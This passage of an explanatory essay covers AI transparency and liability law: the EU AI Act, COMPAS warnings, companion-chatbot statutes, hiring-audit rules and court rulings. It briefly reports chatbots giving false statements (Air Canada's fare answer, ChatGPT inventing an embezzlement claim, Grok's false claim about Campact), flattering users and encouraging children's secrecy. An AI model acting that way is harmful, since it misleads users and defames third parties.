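Article 86 isn't among the postponed provisions. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that duties the amendments don't specifically address keep their original dates, such as the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI. But it is doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk is postponed until December 2027. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk until then. An applicant could reply that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to, and that the list of high-risk areas is already in the Act. Both arguments are reasonable, and a court may have to choose between them.

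Older systems get a larger exemption. The Act will apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Further copies of the same model are exempt on the same terms. A company could start selling an opaque credit model in November 2027 and keep selling it for years without meeting Article 13, as long as it did not change the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

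The exemption may be less useful to lenders than it looks, because credit models get worse as the economy changes and lenders have to update them. Regulators will have to decide whether retraining a network on new loans is a significant change in its design. The exemption could last almost indefinitely if they decide it isn't, but otherwise some lenders may keep an outdated model to avoid the new rules.

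A very simple system may fall outside the AI Act. The Act's definition of an AI system, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers a system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". A points table written entirely by hand probably doesn't do this. If Dun & Bradstreet's method was such a table, the Act would not have helped the woman in Austria, though data protection law did.

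The Act bans some uses of AI outright, but for reasons other than opacity. The 2026 amendments added a ban on systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, even if the systems are fully transparent. The ban took effect on 2 December and covers systems made for this purpose, as well as those whose makers could foresee this use but didn't take adequate precautions.

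### Two systems that nobody could check

Courts have also objected to opaque systems without relying on laws written for algorithms. Houston's school district rated teachers partly with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS that estimates how much a teacher has improved pupils' test results. Teachers could lose their jobs over poor scores. SAS treated its code as a trade secret, and the teachers' expert, who had limited access to the program, couldn't reproduce the scores.

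The teachers' union sued, and in May 2017 a federal judge let one of its claims go to trial. He thought a jury could find that the district had violated the teachers' right to due process by giving them no real way to check scores that might lead to their dismissal. He rejected the union's other main constitutional claims, including the claim that using the scores was irrational. The case settled that October before reaching trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over such scores as long as the scores remained unverifiable.

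Secrecy was the main problem in Houston, but publishing the code might not have been enough. The district had admitted that correcting one teacher's data would mean rerunning the whole analysis, which could change every other teacher's score. To check her result, a teacher would therefore have needed data on her colleagues' pupils and a statistician's help. The judge didn't think SAS should have to reveal its secrets. Instead, if secret scores were incompatible with due process, the district should stop using them for such decisions.

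In the Netherlands, a government system called SyRI combined records from different public bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. The government refused to publish the risk model or its indicators because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. It also didn't automatically tell people when the system flagged them. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law authorising SyRI violated the right to respect for private life, and the government didn't appeal.

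The state told the court that SyRI didn't use deep learning, and the system may have been simple enough for any official to follow. The judges couldn't verify either point because the model was kept secret from them. The court accepted that governments may use new technology to fight fraud, but it objected that the law didn't provide enough transparency and safeguards for anyone to check how the system affected people's private lives.

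An ordinary points table would have raised the same problem in both cases if its owner had kept it secret. The cases are good precedents against secret scoring by public bodies, although Wisconsin's highest court had allowed judges to consult COMPAS the year before the Houston ruling. They are weaker precedents against neural networks, because neither court had to decide what a government should do if it publishes everything about a system and experts still can't explain the system's decisions.

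### Have the duties changed which models firms use?

Some evidence suggests that the credit rule has influenced how models are designed. In 2018 the American credit bureau Equifax introduced a credit-scoring neural network that it had built to produce reasons for refusals. The company restricted the network so that each input could push the score in only one direction. A missed payment, for example, could never improve a score.

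This restriction would rule out model C, in which a short credit history raises the risk of an applicant without a court debt from 10 to 40 per cent but lowers the risk of one with a debt from 50 to 40 per cent. It would allow models A and B, so an applicant still couldn't tell from the letter whether paying her debt would be enough. But fixing a problem listed in the letter would at least never raise her predicted risk. Equifax had a commercial interest in advertising the network as compliant, and one product doesn't show how the whole industry responded.

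FICO's contest, held in the same year, suggests a different response. The organisers asked for a black box with an explanation attached, which is what a company would want if it expected to satisfy the credit rule without giving up complex models.

We learn even less about the choice of model from the court cases. Houston agreed to stop using unverifiable scores for dismissals, and the Dutch government stopped using SyRI, but neither outcome shows that the system was replaced with one that people can follow.

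The effect of the American credit rule is hard to measure because the rule has covered lenders throughout the country for decades, leaving no similar group without the duty. Researchers could compare the models that banks use to refuse loans with those the same banks use to target advertisements, which require no refusal letter. If the credit models were consistently simpler on similar data, the duty would be a plausible reason. Researchers could also check whether lenders switched to more complex models after the CFPB withdrew its circular in May 2025. But tabular foundation models were improving quickly at the same time, so lenders could have switched simply because black-box models had got better.

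## Laws that demand notices, and whether a notice protects the company

The report for Eric Loomis's sentencing hearing warned the judge that the secret COMPAS scores in the case file weren't meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge still cited the high scores as one reason for ruling out probation. When Loomis appealed, the court responded mainly by requiring a longer warning.

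The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, from July 2016, requires any sentencing report with a COMPAS score to tell the judge that:

- the company keeps secret how it weighs the facts and calculates the score
- the scores can identify groups at high risk, but not a particular high-risk person
- some studies have raised questions about whether the scores rate too many minority offenders as high-risk
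- the tool compares people with a national sample, and nobody has yet checked it on people in Wisconsin
- its makers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing

The judge must also name other factors that are enough to support the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the sentencing judge later said it would have been the same without the scores. That may be true, but nobody could test it by repeating the hearing without them.

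Chief Justice Roggensack added that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. This distinction would be hard to enforce, since a judge may not know how much a score has influenced the sentence. Justice Abrahamson pointed out that the Supreme Court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works and got few answers.

The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, *State v. Loomis* (2017), predicted that the warnings would do little. The warnings mention "questions" about bias but not how serious the problem is, so a judge can't tell how much to discount a score. The comment suggested keeping secret tools out of sentencing instead, or restricting them until more studies were available.

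### Did the cautions matter?

*Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested the court's warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience. The participants decided whether to grant bail in real past cases, and the researchers knew which defendants had later reoffended. According to Max Planck Law's summary, the warnings changed people's estimates of the risk and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. Putting the warnings in plain language and adding that the predictions weren't very accurate made essentially no difference.

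Only a much stronger treatment clearly changed decisions. When the researchers combined striking graphical warnings with feedback and payment for correct answers, people followed the machine less. But they mostly rejected its advice when it was closer to the truth, so the treatment did harm. The participants were lay people deciding about bail, and judges passing sentence might respond differently.

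Judges may also rely on the scores less than the court feared. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research in *Man and Machine* and conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on decisions about bail and sentencing. They describe the first randomised trial in a real court, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw a tool's recommendations followed them 70 per cent of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who hadn't seen them.

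If judges already overrule the scores often, a warning that encourages them to do it more could make their decisions better or worse. In another study in the review, some judges made better decisions than the tool, apparently because they picked up relevant facts such as aggravating circumstances. Others did worse than the tool and were too ready to jail people with out-of-state addresses. None of Wisconsin's five cautions helps a judge tell a good reason for overruling a score from a bad one. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) objects more broadly that the court had little evidence that judges' oversight would work.

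### Europe's rule for chatbots

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires a much simpler notice. Companies that make chatbots must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the context (Lexology, *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations*). The notice must be clear and must appear no later than the first interaction, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. A company that breaches the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (FEDIL, *AI Act update*).

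Under the law, something is obvious if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it so. Someone who opens an app called an AI assistant probably needs no notice, while someone who rings a clinic and hears a natural-sounding voice probably does. The Commission published guidelines on such questions in July 2026, but they aren't binding.

Article 50 also requires companies to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text so that software can detect them. Makers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

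The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* lists fraud, impersonation and consumer deception among the reasons for these duties. An identity notice suits that purpose because the clinic's caller might learn something from it, unlike most people in the experiments on such notices. The rule will do little to stop criminals, though, because someone who clones a voice to steal money won't add a notice.

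Article 50 doesn't require a chatbot's maker to tell people how often the chatbot is wrong or what its operator has told it to do. It also wouldn't have helped the woman in Austria, who never talked to the system that scored her.

### Companion chatbots in twelve states

American states have gone further with companion chatbots, which people talk to as they might to a friend. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws that twelve states had passed by September 2026. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

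| Requirement | States |
|---|---|
| Tell users they are dealing with an AI | All 12 |
| Detect talk of suicide or self-harm and refer the user to help | All 12 |
| Give minors extra protection, for example from sexual content | 10 (not New York or Rhode Island) |
| Step up the response to repeated or severe signs of a crisis | Colorado, Georgia, Oregon |
| Make reasonable efforts to estimate users' ages | Colorado, Georgia (in Georgia, only where the risk of sexual content justifies it) |
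| Stop the chatbot from expressly claiming to be human to any user | Washington |

The duty to respond to talk of suicide is more promising than the identity notice because it gives a user in danger a phone number when she may need it, while the notice tells her something she already knows. New York's law also requires reminders, at least every three hours in a long conversation, that the user isn't talking to a human (Pluribus News' *N.Y. enacts companion chatbot guardrails*). Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry that such reminders could hurt lonely users, though nobody has tested this.

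Connecticut's law is closer to a ban. A company may not offer a companion chatbot to minors if it can reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. A notice wouldn't make offering such a chatbot legal, because the test is what the chatbot could do. Read strictly, the rule might exclude almost any chatbot built on a language model, since developers can make harmful answers rare but can't rule them out.

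### New York limits the design

On 28 October 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law on what chatbots may do with children, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features. A chatbot talking to anyone under 18 may not suggest that it is human or has feelings, offer personal opinions, flatter the user, encourage secrecy or promote self-harm. The state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order unlawfully obtained data destroyed, along with any algorithm trained on it.

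Ibrahim and colleagues put warning labels on a chatbot that flattered its users. New York's law instead forbids the flattery, at least for minors, so it doesn't depend on them reading a warning and drawing the right conclusion.

The ban is broader than its title suggests, because it covers any generative AI that holds a continuing conversation, including general-purpose chatbots. It exempts systems that can discuss only a narrow subject, such as customer service. Before providing any of the twelve features, the company must also check that a user isn't a minor, and it can't just take her word that she is an adult. An adult who wants a chatbot with opinions will therefore have to go through an age check, although the company must offer a method that either doesn't need government identification or lets her stay anonymous.

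Some of the features are hard to define. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Levy (2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum asking "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For instance, a chatbot tutor that tells a pupil "Good question" might be flattering her. The law lets the attorney general write more detailed rules, and the companies will probably need them.

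The rule on memory could make a chatbot less safe. It bars a chatbot from using anything a minor said about their own health in an earlier session, or more than 12 hours before. Read literally, the rule stops the chatbot from considering a child's peanut allergy when the child later asks for a recipe. It also conflicts with the idea behind the laws in Colorado, Georgia and Oregon, which require a stronger response when a user repeatedly shows signs of a crisis. If a chatbot can't use what a minor said about suicide yesterday, it may treat today's message as the first sign of a crisis.

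In its memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State, which represents employers, had asked lawmakers to wait, noting that the state's law on reminders had been in effect for less than six months. Waiting for evidence is reasonable if someone is collecting it, but the reminder law does not set up an experiment. The council also objected to letting private individuals sue, and the final text leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

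California chose a third approach in September 2026. According to Levy, developers there must assess a model's risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit. California gives companies more freedom over design than New York does, but the result will depend on how good the auditors' tests are.

### AI therapy in Illinois and Utah

In 2025 Illinois and Utah responded very differently to the risk that someone with a mental illness might rely on a chatbot for treatment.

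Illinois banned AI therapy. Only licensed professionals may conduct therapy offered to the public, and the state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling, but they may not let it talk to clients therapeutically, and they must review any treatment plan it drafts.

Utah allows mental-health chatbots but requires them to identify themselves as AI before the user starts, again after a week without use, and whenever the user asks. Companies may not sell users' identifiable health information, and they must label advertisements. The maximum fine is $2,500 per violation. A company has a defence against some claims if it files a policy with the state on matters such as safety testing and the involvement of therapists, and follows it. That protection depends on what the company does to make the chatbot safer, which is a better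 basis than displaying a notice.

The Illinois ban could deprive some patients of a useful treatment. In a 2025 Dartmouth trial of the chatbot Therabot with 210 adults, users with depression improved considerably more than people on a waiting list. The researchers monitored the conversations, so the trial is better evidence for supervised chatbots than for unsupervised ones. But the ban makes no exception for chatbots that do well in trials, even for patients who would otherwise have no therapist.

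The ban may also be easy to avoid. It applies to services that offer therapy, so a general-purpose chatbot that discusses the same problems without calling itself a therapist is probably outside it. Utah's definition is somewhat broader because it includes a chatbot that a reasonable person would believe can provide therapy. Neither law would do much to protect someone who talks about her troubles with a chatbot she uses mainly for homework.

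We don't know which state has protected its residents better. A useful comparison would count how many people in each state turned to general chatbots, found a human therapist or went without help after the laws took effect. Utah's rules on data and testing may matter more than its notice.

### Hiring tools in New York City

A duty to disclose can also fail because hardly anyone discloses anything. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote to get an independent audit for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary, and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

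For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright of Cornell University and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as job applicants would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6 per cent) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3 per cent).

These figures don't prove that the other employers broke the law, since some may not have used such tools. The law also covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, which under the city's rules means, roughly, that its output outweighs any other factor. An employer can decide privately that its managers give the score less weight than that, and publish nothing. An outsider can't tell this employer from one that has no tool or one that is ignoring the law, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

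The published audits may be misleading too. They report an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = share of the group that the tool selects ÷ share of the most-selected group that it selects

If a tool selects 50 per cent of men and 36 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.72. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Nearly all the ratios in the published audits were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer whose audit found a low ratio also had a strong reason to stop using the tool or decide that the law didn't apply.

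Enforcement was weak as well. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. A similar law would work better if every employer above a certain size had to state whether it used such a tool, because silence would then be a clear breach.

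A candidate who does get the notice can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

### Three rulings on false statements

Companies also use notices to defend themselves after a system makes an error. Courts have so far disagreed about who is responsible, though differences between the cases explain much of the disagreement.

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him he could apply within 90 days of buying his ticket, even if he had already travelled. The airline's policy didn't allow refunds after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

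Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The airline also noted that the chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy. But the tribunal saw no reason a customer should know that one part of a company's website is accurate and another isn't.

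The tribunal didn't have to decide whether a warning such as "This chatbot can make mistakes" would have protected the airline from liability. Its reasoning suggests a general warning might not be enough, because the customer would still have had no particular reason to doubt this answer. A different tribunal could disagree, and the ruling doesn't bind other courts.

OpenAI did better in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia trial court decided in May 2025. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings about false answers, and ChatGPT had told him at one point that it couldn't open the link he gave it. He found within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

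The judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on several grounds. In these circumstances, a reasonable reader wouldn't have taken the output as a statement of fact. Walters also hadn't shown that OpenAI was negligent, or that it knew the output was false or was reckless about whether it was, as American law requires when a public figure sues for defamation. And he had suffered no loss for which he could recover damages. The disclaimers helped OpenAI both as a reason not to believe the output and as evidence that the company had taken care.

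This is weaker protection than it may appear. Riehl didn't believe the accusation, so the court didn't have to decide what would follow if an employer had read the same output, believed it and refused to hire Walters. The disclaimer wouldn't have prevented that harm, and Walters would never have seen it. Whatever Riehl had agreed to, Walters hadn't agreed to bear the risk of ChatGPT's mistakes.

A German court took a stricter view of false public statements. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had falsely claimed on the social network X that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court ordered xAI to stop spreading the claim or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The court attributed the statement to xAI because it was posted from Grok's own account.

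The Hamburg order was preliminary, and Campact asked the court to stop a statement rather than award damages. German law allows such an order without proof that the company was at fault, so evidence of careful warnings matters less than it did in Georgia. A notice shown to the person who questioned Grok also might not reach someone who later came across the reply.

The three cases suggest that a disclaimer protects a company best when the reader of the output had also read the warning and had good reason to doubt the answer. They give little support for the view that a one-line warning under a chat box shifts responsibility from the company to everyone affected. Larger cases may soon test this. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot hurt children and deceived adults in breach of consumer protection laws.

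### Who pays for the mistakes

A notice can change who bears a loss without making the loss much smaller. In the invented example of an insurer's chatbot, 940 customers accepted a wrong answer when there was no warning, and 880 accepted it when a warning doubled the number who doubted it. If each customer who accepted the answer lost $100, the total loss would be $94,000 without the warning and $88,000 with it.

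| | Total loss | Company pays | Customers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice, company liable | $94,000 | $94,000 | $0 |
| Notice that changes nobody's behaviour, company protected | $94,000 | $0 | $94,000 |
| Notice that doubles the number of doubters, company protected | $88,000 | $0 | $88,000 |

Even the notice that works leaves customers $88,000 worse off than if the company had remained liable, because it prevents $6,000 of losses and shifts the rest from the company to them.

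The change also affects whether the company fixes the chatbot. Suppose a repair costs $50,000 and would prevent 80 per cent of the errors. If the company were liable, the repair would save it $75,200 in compensation and so be worth paying for. If the notice protected the company, the repair would save it no compensation, and it might leave the chatbot as it was unless it feared losing customers. The notice could then cause harm overall, because without it the losses would have fallen to $18,800.

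Making users responsible for a chatbot's mistakes is sometimes sensible. If a customer can check an answer in ten seconds and the company can't prevent the error at a reasonable cost, the customer is better able to avoid the loss. A free chatbot might also disappear if its maker had to pay for every mistake. These are good arguments for protecting a company that gives a specific warning and an easy way to check. They are much weaker when checking means reading a 60-page policy, or when the person who loses money never used the chatbot.

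A court could therefore ask the company for evidence that people who saw its notice caught more errors. The company could get this evidence from a randomised test like those researchers already run. If the notice failed the test, it would give the company little or no protection. The court could also ask whether a safer design was available, as American courts do with tyres and other products.

New York's new law is stricter about breaches of its own rules. It voids any contract term that makes a person take on liability for those breaches in exchange for using the service. A company whose chatbot encourages a child to keep secrets can't avoid a penalty on the grounds that the child ticked a box. The provision doesn't cover ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong answer about a refund.
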